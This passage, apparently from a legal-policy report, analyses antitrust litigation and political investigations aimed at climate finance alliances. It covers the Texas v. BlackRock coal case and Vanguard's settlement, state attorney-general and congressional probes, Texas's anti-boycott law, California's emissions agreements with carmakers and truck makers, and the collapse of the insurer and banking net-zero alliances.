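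On May 22, 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took the other side in a statement of interest, a document in which the government gives its view on a case to which it is not a party. They argued that a stake too small to give its owner control can still violate Section 7 if it is large enough to influence the company's decisions in a way that harms competition. The government had brought such cases before, including one in the 1970s against a bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of a competitor.

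In the agencies' view, an investor breaks the law when it discourages competition among the companies in which it holds shares and so harms their customers. The agencies did not ask for a ban on common ownership, and they said asset managers could still discuss "best practices for governance structures and oversight processes" with a company's directors. Their statement did not bind the judge, but he let the government take part in the oral argument and repeatedly cited its views. Because of the statement, the managers also could not argue that federal enforcers rejected the states' reading of federal law.

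### What the judge had to decide

Judge Kernodle ruled on August 1, 2025, on the managers' motions to dismiss, which asked him to end the case before either side had to produce evidence. At this stage, a federal judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Those facts must make the claim "plausible, not merely conceivable", a standard that the Supreme Court applied to antitrust conspiracies in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007. In that case, phone customers pointed out that the regional phone companies stayed out of one another's territory. The Court dismissed the suit because each company might have done so for its own reasons.

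If a complaint alleged only that two petrol stations on the same corner raised their prices by ten cents on Monday morning, it would fail, since the second station may have read the first one's sign. If the complaint added that the owners had dinner together on Sunday and that neither had raised prices in a year, a judge would probably let it continue. The owners might still be innocent, because they may have talked about football at dinner and a refinery may have raised its prices that night. The ruling would mean only that the plaintiff could ask for their messages and question them under oath.

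The states will face harder tests later. After both sides exchange evidence, the managers can ask for summary judgment, and the states will then need actual evidence that tends to rule out independent action. If they get past that stage, they must persuade a jury or judge at trial that an agreement was more likely than not. In ESG Dive, Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor at Case Western Reserve University, noted how much the managers had to show to win a dismissal. Judge Kernodle wrote that courts rarely grant motions to dismiss, and that the states might ultimately be unable to prove each federal theory.

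### Shares and votes

The judge dismissed only three of the 21 counts, one from Louisiana and two from Nebraska, all under consumer protection and unfair trade laws. All the antitrust claims survived. He let the state antitrust claims go forward because all the parties agreed that they should be decided the same way as the federal ones. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, an online list of filings in the case, mistakenly reports that he dismissed them.

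The main question on the Clayton Act claim was whether the managers qualified for the exception for passive investors. The judge considered only whether they had used their shares to lessen competition, which would disqualify them. He read "using" stock to include voting and talking to executives, and found that the states had plausibly alleged that the managers did both to reduce coal output. The managers objected that this reading would gut the exception, since every large investor votes and talks to companies. The judge answered that investors may still do both as long as they do not try to reduce competition.

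That answer makes it hard for a cautious investor to know in advance which requests are allowed. Asking a coal company for an emissions target could be like asking an airline for a better safety committee, which is obviously fine, or like asking two rival airlines to cancel flights, which obviously isn't. It depends on what the investor wants and what the company does next, and a court may not decide until years later.

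The judge relied heavily on the Supreme Court's decision about du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors. He noted that the three managers' combined stakes exceeded that figure in all but two of the coal companies. But du Pont was a single company, and adding together the shares of three separate firms makes sense mainly if they were acting together. The Clayton Act claim therefore probably depends more on proof of an agreement than the Act's wording suggests. The judge acknowledged that he knew of no earlier decision on whether overlapping stakes of this kind can violate Section 7.

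The judge called the fund industry's warnings overstated because the states were challenging how the shares were used, not ownership alone. He added that index funds should ask Congress if they need special treatment, the same advice the Supreme Court gave the engineers in 1978.

### Pledges as evidence of an agreement

The most important part of the ruling for future alliances is the judge's reasoning about agreement. Judge Kernodle rejected the states' argument that the managers' membership in the two climate initiatives was direct evidence of a conspiracy, comparable to a recording of competitors fixing prices. He wrote that a manager that signs a public pledge makes a commitment to the public, but not necessarily to the other signatories. The states agreed that not every signatory had joined the alleged conspiracy. The judge also declined to say that an illegal agreement was made within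 either initiative.

The judge accepted the asset managers' memberships in climate alliances as circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. All three made similar public statements and then voted their shares or met with coal executives. Parallel conduct like this is not enough to show an agreement, so the states also needed "plus factors", which are additional facts that suggest the firms coordinated. The judge found three and concluded that the states had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, though he called it "a close call".

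One plus factor was the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". Courts often ask whether defendants had a common motive to conspire, but the motive is usually money. Here the judge inferred a moral motive from the pledges, and in State Street's case from its announcement of why it had joined Climate Action 100+. A good cause could therefore help to prove that an agreement existed, even though under the precedents it could not excuse one.

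This is the weakest step in the ruling. Hundreds of investors believed climate change was dangerous, and most presumably reached that opinion independently of BlackRock. Such a common belief does little to distinguish firms that coordinated from firms that read the same scientific reports. If courts gave much weight to a shared belief in a danger, any competitors who spoke openly about a common risk would be creating evidence against themselves, and firms that said the least would face the least legal risk.

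The judge's better argument about motive works whether the managers cared about the climate or about profits. One shareholder with 10% of a coal company may not be able to change its plans, but three with a combined 30% have a much better chance, so each gains from an understanding that the others will push in the same direction. The judge also listed a financial motive as a plus factor, because the managers held billions of dollars' worth of coal shares and coal companies had made large profits in 2022. The remaining plus factor was the alleged effort to make the coal companies disclose their plans.

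The managers compared the climate initiatives to ordinary trade associations, which courts have long tolerated. The judge disagreed because the initiatives asked for commitments and their goals threatened the whole coal industry. In the precedent the managers cited, a trade group had only licensed its logo to products that met a quality standard, and manufacturers could ignore the standard and keep selling. The judge also gave little weight to differences in how the three managers had behaved. He wrote that members of a conspiracy need not all do the same things or join at the same time, and that a minor participant is as liable as a leader.

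The judge did refuse to treat the alleged agreement as illegal per se. The per se rule covers competitors who agree to reduce output in their own industry, but the managers do not mine coal. The states alleged that investors had agreed to pressure competitors in another industry. The managers called such an agreement "the first of its kind", and the states did not dispute this. Courts use the per se rule only for restraints they know well, so the judge applied the rule of reason, and the states will have to prove that the alleged agreement harmed competition. AI developers could not count on the same treatment, since an agreement among them to delay new systems would concern their own products.

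### When disclosure reveals future output

The states' claim about information concerns disclosure, which is usually the safest thing an alliance can ask for. They say the managers wanted coal companies to publish, among other things, the emissions that customers would cause by burning their coal. Suppose burning a ton of a company's coal releases two tons of carbon dioxide, and the company announces that its customers' emissions will fall to 100 million tons in 2030. Any rival can divide by two and learn that the company plans to sell 50 million tons of coal that year. If several producers publish such targets, each can see that the others plan to sell less coal, and none needs to fear losing customers by doing the same.

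The judge found this theory plausible too. He noted that courts are more suspicious of exchanges of present and future prices than of past ones, and that exchanging information about output can raise the same problem. A bank that reports last year's emissions in a common format is therefore in a stronger position than a coal producer that reports how much it will sell in ten years. The managers can reasonably reply that shareholders need to know whether a company's mines will still be worth something in 2040, and they will have a chance to argue this under the rule of reason.

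### BlackRock's "non-ESG" funds

Five states brought separate consumer protection claims against BlackRock alone, and claims from four of them survived. The claims concern four funds that BlackRock marketed with a notice that the fund "does not seek to follow a sustainable, impact or ESG investment strategy." BlackRock voted the shares in those funds, and the states say that it used the votes to promote its climate goals, misleading customers who had chosen the funds to avoid ESG.

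BlackRock replied that an investment strategy means the choice of stocks, and that it had published its voting policy. It also said it could not have called these products ESG funds without breaking a federal rule on fund names. Judge Kernodle found the phrase ambiguous enough for a reasonable customer to misunderstand. He also pointed out that BlackRock could have avoided the problem with the naming rule by not describing the funds as either ESG or non-ESG.

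These claims are less novel than the antitrust ones and may be easier to win. The states need to show that BlackRock told its customers one thing and did another, not that it made an agreement with anyone or that coal became more expensive.

Both sides exaggerated somewhat in their reactions to the ruling. As Berman Tabacco's *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action to Proceed* recounts, Paxton called it a "major victory" over an "investment cartel", although the judge had not found that any cartel existed. BlackRock said the case rested on the "absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", but the judge had described a theory in which the shareholders conspired with one another.

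### Vanguard's settlement

Vanguard left the case seven months later. The parties signed the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) on February 25, 2026. Vanguard agreed to pay the thirteen states $29.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million each, but admitted nothing and denied breaking the law. The next day, the parties filed the *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. The order prevents the states from suing Vanguard again on the same claims.

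Vanguard also agreed to "passivity commitments", which last five years and govern how its own US funds deal with American companies. It may not take part in any organisation that advocates specific targets for output or emissions, or that requires its members to commit to climate goals in their investing or engagement. The agreement names the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, Climate Action 100+ and Ceres, a nonprofit that organises investors on climate issues. Vanguard must also leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network whose members promise to consider ESG factors.

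Vanguard may not urge a company to reduce its carbon emissions, even when acting alone. It also may not nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals, ask other shareholders for their votes, or threaten to sell its shares to get its way. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) describes the ban on such threats as the most notable term, though it restricts an index fund little because the fund has to hold the shares anyway. At the start of every meeting with a company, Vanguard has to explain that its funds do not intend to influence the company's strategy.

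Several of these terms are stricter than antitrust law. Without the settlement, Vanguard could ask a steel company to cut its emissions, and it would not risk a conspiracy charge as long as it acted alone. The agreement still lets Vanguard vote and discuss corporate governance, and ask about risks that securities regulators require companies to disclose. Vanguard could probably also join a group that only writes a reporting format, as long as the group does not promote targets or require climate commitments.

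How much Vanguard gave up is debatable. It had left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2022 and had never belonged to Climate Action 100+, as Banking Dive noted when the states sued. It had also announced in November 2025 that its US business would leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Pays $29.5 Million to Settle Multi-State Anti-ESG Lawsuit*. Investment Executive quotes Vanguard as saying the terms "reaffirm our longstanding practices" and Paxton as saying the settlement "fundamentally resets the precedent" for large investors. Vanguard's description is more accurate about its daily business, but the company can no longer change its mind before 2031.

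Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that the ban on joining coalitions was the states' real target. The law firm adds that a ban this broad raises serious First Amendment concerns and would probably have faced a constitutional challenge if Vanguard had not accepted it voluntarily. A defendant can agree to any lawful term it prefers to a trial, so the settlement is not a reliable guide to what a court would order.

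Vanguard also promised to help the states with the rest of their case. It must hand over documents from up to eight employees for 2020 to 2024, provide up to three witnesses, and produce its communications with the climate initiatives. This cooperation is probably worse for BlackRock and State Street than the payment, because it gives the states access to a former co-defendant's files. If the two companies lose, they could owe the whole trebled award minus Vanguard's $29.5 million.

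### Who may recover for expensive coal

On March 16, 2026, BlackRock and State Street filed a motion for partial judgment on the pleadings, asking the judge to remove part of the case. Like a motion to dismiss, it raises a legal question that a judge can answer without hearing evidence. Law360 reports that the two firms object to claims based on electricity purchases, which they consider too far removed from coal. They say the chain from their investments to household bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties."

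The rule that usually limits federal damages to direct buyers comes from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Illinois Brick v. Illinois*. The state of Illinois had paid for buildings that contained overpriced concrete blocks, but masonry contractors had bought the blocks from the makers and passed on the cost. The Court ruled against the state, reasoning that otherwise a defendant might have to pay twice for the same overcharge, and courts would have to work out how much of it each buyer in the chain had absorbed.

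Suppose an illegal agreement raises the price of coal by $3 a ton, and a power company buys one million tons. The company overpays by $3 million, recovers $2 million of it by raising households' rates, and absorbs the other $1 million. Under *Illinois Brick*, it can sue for the full $3 million, or $9 million after trebling, even though it lost only $1 million. The households that paid the other $2 million get nothing under federal law, and a state that sues on their behalf has no better claim.

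The Supreme Court applied the rule to energy bills in *Kansas v. UtiliCorp United* in 1990. Kansas and Missouri, both plaintiffs in the coal case, had sued on behalf of residents who bought natural gas from a utility that had allegedly paid too much for it. The Court ruled against them 5–4, even though utilities typically pass such costs on to their customers. The precedent makes it hard for the states to collect federal damages for household electricity bills.

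The states have several ways to limit the loss. *Illinois Brick* does not stop indirect buyers from asking for an injunction, so the states can still seek an order that changes how the managers use their shares. A state that bought coal itself, for example to heat a university, might claim damages as a direct buyer. Some plaintiff states, including Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska, allow indirect buyers to recover damages under their own antitrust laws. *Red State AGs Fight Bid To Trim Suit Against BlackRock* (Perera, 2026) reports that the attorneys general say the managers are wrong about the effect of the Supreme Court's decision.

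Even a direct buyer of coal faces a complication, because it paid Peabody or another producer, and no producer is a defendant. Federal courts often let a buyer sue one member of a conspiracy over goods it bought from another member. But the states mainly portray the coal companies as targets of pressure, and the judge described the alleged agreement as one among investors. The more the states stress that the managers coerced the producers, the harder it may be for a buyer to argue that it bought from a member of the conspiracy.

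A similar problem helped defeat a suit from the other side of the climate dispute, in which Michigan accused oil companies of colluding to delay the move to cleaner energy and so raising prices for consumers. A court dismissed the case in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused energy overcharges, according to *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026). The decision does not bind the Texas court, but it suggests that judges may hesitate to connect corporate climate policy with household bills, whichever side makes the claim.

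### The case after May 2026

The two managers filed their final brief on the damages motion in early May 2026. Law360's list of reports ends with that brief, on May 5, and the Climate Litigation Database's list of filings ends with the states' response of April 13. Neither list includes a ruling on the motion or a trial date.

Texas officials once blacklisted BlackRock for its climate policies, but Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*, reports that the company has won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. It would not be surprising if BlackRock were the second manager to settle. If State Street then settled too, a court might never decide whether the three managers had an agreement or whether it raised the price of coal.

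The August 2025 ruling is one trial judge's opinion, and other judges may disagree with it. Defendants usually cannot appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so no higher court has yet considered the ruling's reasoning about moral motives or combined stakes. The ruling still matters to anyone thinking of joining an alliance, because it shows that a public pledge, similar votes and a common cause can be enough to expose a firm to years of litigation, even without any evidence of a private conversation among the members.

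The settlement is even weaker evidence of who was right. Suppose a firm is 90% sure of winning, would spend another $20 million on lawyers, and would owe $500 million if it lost. Going to trial would cost it $70 million on average, so settling for $29.5 million would be sensible. A firm that expected to lose would accept the same terms even more readily, and nobody outside Vanguard knows which description fits it better.

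The evidence most likely to settle the matter is in the managers' own records. An email in which two of them agreed on how to vote their Peabody shares would help the states more than all the public pledges combined. Vanguard's files for 2020 to 2024 are an obvious place to look for one. If the states find only that three stewardship teams reached similar conclusions separately, they will still have the statistics from the Powder River Basin but will have trouble proving a conspiracy.

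## What investigations by attorneys general and Congress did

The coal suit is unusual because a judge has ruled on part of it. Most official accusations against the climate alliances came in letters, subpoenas and congressional reports, and no court ever decided whether they were true. The accusations prove little about whether the alliances broke the law, but they show how much officials can burden a member before having to prove anything.

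### From six banks to 130 investors

On October 19, 2022, nineteen Republican state attorneys general served civil investigative demands on Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. A civil investigative demand is like a subpoena, but an attorney general can issue one before filing a lawsuit. Missouri, Arizona, Kentucky and Texas led the group. Chief Investment Officer's *A Coalition of Republican Attorneys General Targets Banks for Net-Zero Alliance Membership* names 14 of the states and says confidentiality rules kept the other five secret.

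The attorneys general sought documents about the six banks' role in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They cited consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nineteen State AGs Launch Investigation Into Six Major Banks* (2022), although their underlying complaint was that competitors were acting together. Missouri's attorney general said the alliance would "starve companies engaged in fossil fuel-related activities of credit", according to Orrick's *States launch investigation into banks' ESG investing and banking* (2022). Oklahoma's attorney general, John O'Connor, said he joined because "America is not run by the UN" and because the banks were attacking the state's fossil fuel producers, consumers and jobs. The states announced no finding against the banks, all of which later left the alliance.

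In a May 2023 letter, 23 attorneys general directly accused the insurers of antitrust violations, saying they had agreed on targets and boycotted energy companies. The insurers' alliance closed the next year, and no state had sued it. Attorneys general had been writing to asset managers since 2022. Nineteen wrote to BlackRock that August, and 21 wrote to more than 50 managers on March 30, 2023. Utah's attorney general and others wrote to members of Climate Action 100+ on April 3, 2024, and 17 attorneys general also wrote to American asset managers. Climate Action 100+ replied that the letter from the 17 had "misunderstood and misrepresented" its work, according to Must Read Alaska's *House Judiciary report*, and that climate risk is a financial risk that investors do well to act on. The inquiry into asset managers was the only one that led to a major antitrust suit, the coal case.

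Meanwhile, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee was running its own investigation. By June 2024 it had subpoenaed nine organisations, among them BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard and Ceres. A congressional committee can propose laws, publish its findings and compel people to hand over documents, but it cannot sue or fine anyone. A spokesperson for Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, told Insurance Journal (2024) that the goal was "to inform legislative reforms".

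The committee's staff published their first report on June 11, 2024, accusing a "climate cartel" of violating the Sherman Act. On July 30, Jordan and Thomas Massie, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, demanded information from more than 130 companies, retirement systems and government pension programmes about their membership in Climate Action 100+. The committee said it was examining whether existing penalties were enough to deter collusion, but The Washington Times (2024) also quotes it as saying members "must answer for their involvement in prioritizing woke investments". In a second report, on December 13, the committee claimed "substantial evidence of collusion", according to Bloomberg Law's *House Committee Says It Finds Evidence of 'Climate Cartel'* (2024), and described a campaign to replace ExxonMobil directors in 2021. By then more than 70 investors had left Climate Action 100+,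 ESG Dive reported.

### What the committee found in the files

The House Judiciary Committee's *Climate Control* (2024), which is based on 272,294 documents, argues that the members of Climate Action 100+ had in effect agreed to restrict output. It reasons that every member promised to press companies to cut their emissions, that the world has to burn less fossil fuel to reach net zero, and that consumers pay more when companies produce less. The states make the same inference in the coal suit, where it is more convincing because a coal company has few ways to cut its emissions other than producing less coal.

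The most useful documents concern what members wanted from companies. In strategy papers from October 2021, Climate Action 100+ described itself as being "about action at this point, not just words/commitments/disclosure", and a 2020 work plan discussed replacing directors at "recalcitrant companies". These documents weaken the usual defense of investors accused of collusion, which is that they asked only for information. They do not prove a violation, because shareholders are allowed to replace directors.

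Other exhibits are colourful but less important. The staff emphasised an email in Ceres's files that compared Climate Action 100+ to "the global Navy" in a world war over net zero, but the comparison does not show what any two competitors agreed to do. The passages about eating less beef came from the public website of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation.

The House Judiciary Committee's Democrats answered on the same day with *Unsustainable and Unoriginal* (2024), a 121-page report based on the same investigation. It argues that alliance members had acted independently, that no alliance could make them do anything, and that the big asset managers would be foolish to conspire against oil companies they partly own. It also points out that the Republicans had not taken their evidence to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Republicans blamed the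 Biden administration for failing to investigate.

The Democrats' argument that record American oil and gas production rules out harm is weak, because production might have been even higher without the pressure. The Democrats conceded that the antitrust agencies would have proper grounds to investigate if financial firms used market power to restrict access to capital, which is roughly what the attorneys general suspected the banks of doing. Both parties therefore accepted that some climate agreements could be illegal, but disagreed about whether these were. *Climate Risks and Antitrust* (2024), a comparison of the two reports by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concluded that joint work on climate risk is not inherently anticompetitive.

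### How an investigation costs money without a finding

The obvious cost of complying was legal fees. If a lawyer checked 50 documents an hour and charged $300 an hour, checking the documents the committee received would have taken about 5,400 hours and cost $1.6 million. The actual cost was probably higher, because companies also have to read documents they end up not handing over. BlackRock could easily afford its share. The Democratic staff said the burden fell hardest on small firms and nonprofits, and that the majority had refused to narrow its requests or say which documents it wanted first.

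For a large firm, the greater danger is what the documents contain. In an ordinary antitrust suit, the plaintiff has to survive a motion to dismiss before it can read the defendants' emails. An attorney general can use a civil investigative demand to read them before deciding whether to sue. A congressional committee can publish the emails, which any private plaintiff can then quote in a complaint. An employee's careless joke about a "cartel" could become an exhibit even if the firm did nothing wrong.

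The Democrats claim that this was the plan. In June 2021 the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank they say is funded by the oil and gas lobby, published a guide to bringing Sherman Act claims against climate initiatives. According to the Democrats, one of its officials told a conference in 2022 that state legislators should subpoena "truckloads" of documents from financial firms and pass them to Republican attorneys general. This suggests that some of the investigators' allies had chosen the defendants before anyone had seen the evidence, though using an advocacy group's legal theory is legal, and environmental groups also take ideas to sympathetic officials.

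### Texas's boycott law

States are also customers of financial firms and can punish them by withdrawing their business. In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which bars state bodies from investing in or contracting with companies that "boycott" fossil fuel companies. State pension funds had to sell their holdings in financial firms that the state listed as boycotters. According to the National Law Review, vendors with ten or more employees could not get a state contract worth more than $100,000 unless they promised not to boycott. Other Republican states copied the law.

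Antitrust law lets a bank refuse to lend to coal mines if it decides alone, but Senate Bill 13 can count that decision as a boycott. The bill defines a boycott as refusing to deal with an energy company, or doing anything intended to penalise one or limit business with it, without an "ordinary business purpose". The Texas comptroller, who manages the state's money, decides which financial firms meet that definition and does not need to show that they agreed with one another.

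The comptroller put BlackRock on the first list in August 2022 and removed it in June 2025, after the company had left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. By then BlackRock was a defendant in the coal suit, which Texas's attorney general did not drop. Leaving an alliance could restore a firm's access to state business, but the states could still seek damages for its years of membership. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive joined Governor Greg Abbott to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades. Bernd describes it as one of the company's largest dealings with a public institution since the boycott law passed.

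Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had been reviewing whether Wells Fargo was boycotting energy companies. On December 20, 2024, after the bank left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, he announced that Texas would end the review and that state bodies could do business with the bank. Rives (2024) reported that Paxton took credit for the departure and urged other firms to follow. Wells Fargo gave no reason for leaving, so nobody outside the bank knows how much the review influenced its decision, but the announcement showed other banks that they could benefit from leaving too.

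The American Sustainable Business Council, a business group, challenged the law in 2024 on behalf of members that included two blacklisted firms. In early February 2026, federal judge Alan Albright struck it down under the First and Fourteenth Amendments. Its ban on any action "intended to penalize" oil companies could cover speeches against fossil fuels or membership in a group that opposes them. Judge Albright also found the law too vague for firms to know how to comply, and found that it had already led to discriminatory enforcement (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG "Boycott" Law*). Blacklisted firms had said they had ordinary business reasons for their decisions, and the comptroller had rejected this without explanation.

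On May 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit put the ruling on hold, so Texas could enforce the law again during the appeal. The order, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, is a single sentence with no reasons. Two of the three judges were Democratic appointees, which makes the order hard to dismiss as partisan. The third, James Ho, wrote separately that the law is "about spending, not speech" and that officials are "allowed to boycott those who boycott others", according to the Climate Litigation Database.

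### Two agreements California wanted

Companies can face an antitrust investigation even if a government asked for their agreement. Federal antitrust officials investigated car and truck makers despite that kind of support from California.

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with the California Air Resources Board to meet emissions standards tougher than those President Trump wanted. Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on August 21. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation the next day and wrote to the companies on August 28. Officials wanted to know whether the four had agreed on the outlines among themselves before going to the board, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe of Auto Makers in CA Emissions Deal*. The question was reasonable because competitors may lobby a government together but may not agree privately to limit what they sell. The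 department found no violation and closed the case in February 2020.

John Elias, a lawyer in the department's own antitrust division, told Congress in June 2020 that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after the tweets. Asked about the investigation by a member of Congress, he said it "did not appear to be in good faith", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2020). The department strongly disagreed. The dates are not disputed, and the timing is suspicious, but officials can also open a legitimate case because of something they read in the news.

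Burkholder's *Weaponized Uncertainty*, an undergraduate law review article, uses the carmakers as an example of how investigations work as "de facto enforcement" that breaks up climate agreements without a ruling. They are a poor example because the four that had made the deal with California kept to it and signed final versions in August 2020, although other carmakers sided with the Trump administration against the state. The investigation had lasted less than six months, and the four companies still had a state government on their side.

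In the fall of 2022, the California Air Resources Board began negotiating with the truck makers' trade association, which had sued it that year for giving manufacturers too little time to meet a new standard. The negotiations led to the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023, in which the board agreed to ease some of its rules and give manufacturers more time. In return, the companies promised not to challenge the rules and to follow them in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the state's power to impose them. The agreement contained no penalties, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025).

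Four of the signatories, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo, make about 99% of the heavy trucks sold in the United States. Nebraska sued them in a state court in November 2024, alleging they had conspired to sell fewer diesel trucks and to raise prices in Nebraska to pay for electric ones. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling the federal permissions California needed for several of its rules. On August 7 the Justice Department ordered three of the four companies to stop complying with the partnership. Meanwhile, California's governor had told officials to favour manufacturers that complied with it when buying vehicles for the state. The companies sued California on August 11.

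The next day the FTC closed its own antitrust investigation in exchange for written promises. Each company promised to ignore the partnership's limits when selling trucks and never to try to enforce them against another signatory. Each also promised not to sign another agreement with a state if the agreement fixed output or emissions and let competitors enforce it, or if it would outlast the state's legal authority. The Commission said in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) that closing the case should not be read as a finding that no violation had occurred. The same month, Nebraska dropped its suit after the companies agreed that the partnership was "void". The companies admitted no liability, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Challenge to Illegal "Clean Truck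 Partnership"*.

The FTC had a better case than the Justice Department did in 2019. State regulations are usually immune from federal antitrust law, but the FTC doubted that this immunity covered a single contract signed by nearly every competitor in a market. The companies had promised to obey the rules whatever the courts decided, a promise FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". One of those rules would have allowed only zero-emission trucks from the 2036 model year. California never obtained federal permission for it, so the companies had promised each other and the state to stop selling diesel trucks there under a rule the state could not enforce. The FTC added that future California voters would have had no obvious way to change the contract.

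But much of the harm the FTC described came from the regulations and would have occurred without the partnership. The agency cited higher prices and fewer diesel trucks in California, but did not try to separate the agreement's effects from those of the rules. No court has decided the antitrust question. On October 31, 2025, a federal judge barred California from enforcing the partnership, in a case mainly about whether federal law overrides the state's rules. California's regulator said it was pleased that the judge had rejected most of the manufacturers' claims, according to FreightWaves' *Judge blocks CARB's Clean Truck Partnership enforcement*. In June 2026, the two sides were still asking the judge to decide the case without a trial.

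### Output cuts nobody voted for

The attorneys general have a serious democratic argument. Congress has never ordered the country to reach net zero or stop mining coal. If a few dozen financial firms agree to bring that about, households pay through their electricity bills and cannot vote the firms out. Much of the money the firms use to apply pressure also belongs to other people, including retired state employees who may disagree with how a manager uses their shares. Evidence of any secret agreement between competitors would be in their files, so someone has to demand those files to find out whether there was one. By this account, a lawful alliance should have little to fear from an investigation.

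This argument applies best to the banks and asset managers. It is weaker against the truck makers, because Californians had elected the government that wanted the partnership. The FTC answered that if a contract still binds companies after the law behind it has failed, it is no longer the voters' decision. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025) add in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that California's market is so large that its rules affect truck buyers in every other state, who never voted for them. Nearly three dozen House Democrats voted with the Republicans to overturn California's vehicle rules.

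Critics reply that the officials cared more about the target than the conduct. Only Republican attorneys general joined the bank investigation, and House Republicans boasted that their "aggressive oversight" had led members to quit, although the inquiry was meant to inform legislation. Texas also used its own money to put pressure on investors, the same tactic it objected to when investors used it on energy companies. Judge Ho answers that a state may choose how to spend public funds. Antitrust law generally doesn't restrict such choices, so this answer supports the Texas law's legality, but it is a weaker defense of the law's consistency.

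The critics are probably right that investigators chose their targets for political reasons, but this does not make the legal theory wrong. President Biden's FTC chair had also said there was no ESG exemption from antitrust law, and a judge found the states' coal claims plausible. A firm considering an alliance has to plan for both well-founded and partisan investigations, and it has few ways to stop a partisan one early. The business group that challenged the Texas boycott law waited more than a year for a ruling that blocked the law for less than four months.

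## Why members left the alliances

Republican officials often claimed credit when a large firm left a climate alliance, and the timing partly supports them. But within about two years, the biggest American banks faced investigations, a new president, threats to their business with state governments and stricter climate rules, and most never explained why they left. The departures fit some explanations better than others, but they don't prove why any particular board chose to leave.

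The insurers' member counts in the table below come from S&P Global, Insurance Journal's *Insurers Look to Loosen UN Climate Alliance Rules After Member Exodus* (2023) and Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*. The banks' counts come from Climate Home's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*, The Japan Times (2025) and ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*.

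| Date | Alliance | What happened | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2023 | Insurers | Munich Re leaves | 29 |
| May 22, 2023 | Insurers | Swiss Re becomes the fourth to leave | 27 |
| May 29, 2023 | Insurers | Japan's MS&AD becomes the fourteenth to leave | 17 |
| July 5, 2023 | Insurers | The alliance drops the duty to set targets | 12 |
| February 15, 2024 | Climate Action 100+ | The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street leave; BlackRock moves its membership to its international arm | Hundreds |
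| April 25, 2024 | Insurers | UNEP closes the alliance | None (11 at the last count) |
| December 2024 to January 7, 2025 | Banks | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan leave | Not reported |
| January 2025 | Asset managers | BlackRock leaves; the initiative suspends its work on January 13 | List withdrawn |
| January and February 2025 | Banks | Canada's six largest banks leave, then Australia's Macquarie | 135 |
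| March 2025 | Banks | Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura, Mitsubishi UFJ and Norinchukin leave | About 130 |
| April 15, 2025 | Banks | Members loosen the rules; Triodos leaves | 128 |
| July 11 to August 7, 2025 | Banks | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave | Not reported |
| August 27, 2025 | Banks | The alliance suspends its work and calls a vote | List withdrawn |
| October 3, 2025 | Banks | The alliance announces the result and closes | None |
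| February 25, 2026 | Asset managers | The initiative relaunches with weaker commitments | More than 250 |

The largest banks left the banking alliance, while most of the smaller ones stayed. Between the alliance's peak and April 2025, membership fell about 12%, from 145 banks to 128, but members' combined assets fell 36%, from $74 trillion to $47 trillion.

### The insurers

Munich Re gave the clearest reason of any firm. Its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said the company would do better alone because there were so few ways to cut emissions collectively without "material antitrust risks," according to Insurance Journal's *Munich Re Exits Insurance Climate Group, Citing 'Material' Legal Risks* (2023). Net Zero Investor's *Munich Re exits Net Zero Insurance Alliance over antitrust risks* reports that the company kept its own goals, including a 29% cut in the emissions of its investment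 portfolio by 2025.

The attorneys general's letter of May 15, 2023, probably hastened the departures that followed, though it cannot have caused Munich Re's, which came six weeks earlier. Only three insurers had left before the letter arrived. Swiss Re left a week after it, telling reporters that its sustainability strategy was unchanged, according to Rives (2023), and ten more insurers had left by May 29. No other official action came so shortly before so many exits.

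The insurers' July 31 deadline for their first targets was also approaching, which gave any insurer that disliked the targets a reason to leave before then. On July 5 the alliance removed that reason by telling members they had "no obligation to set or publish targets", Insurance Times reported. A campaigner quoted in the same article said this made the alliance "an empty shell".

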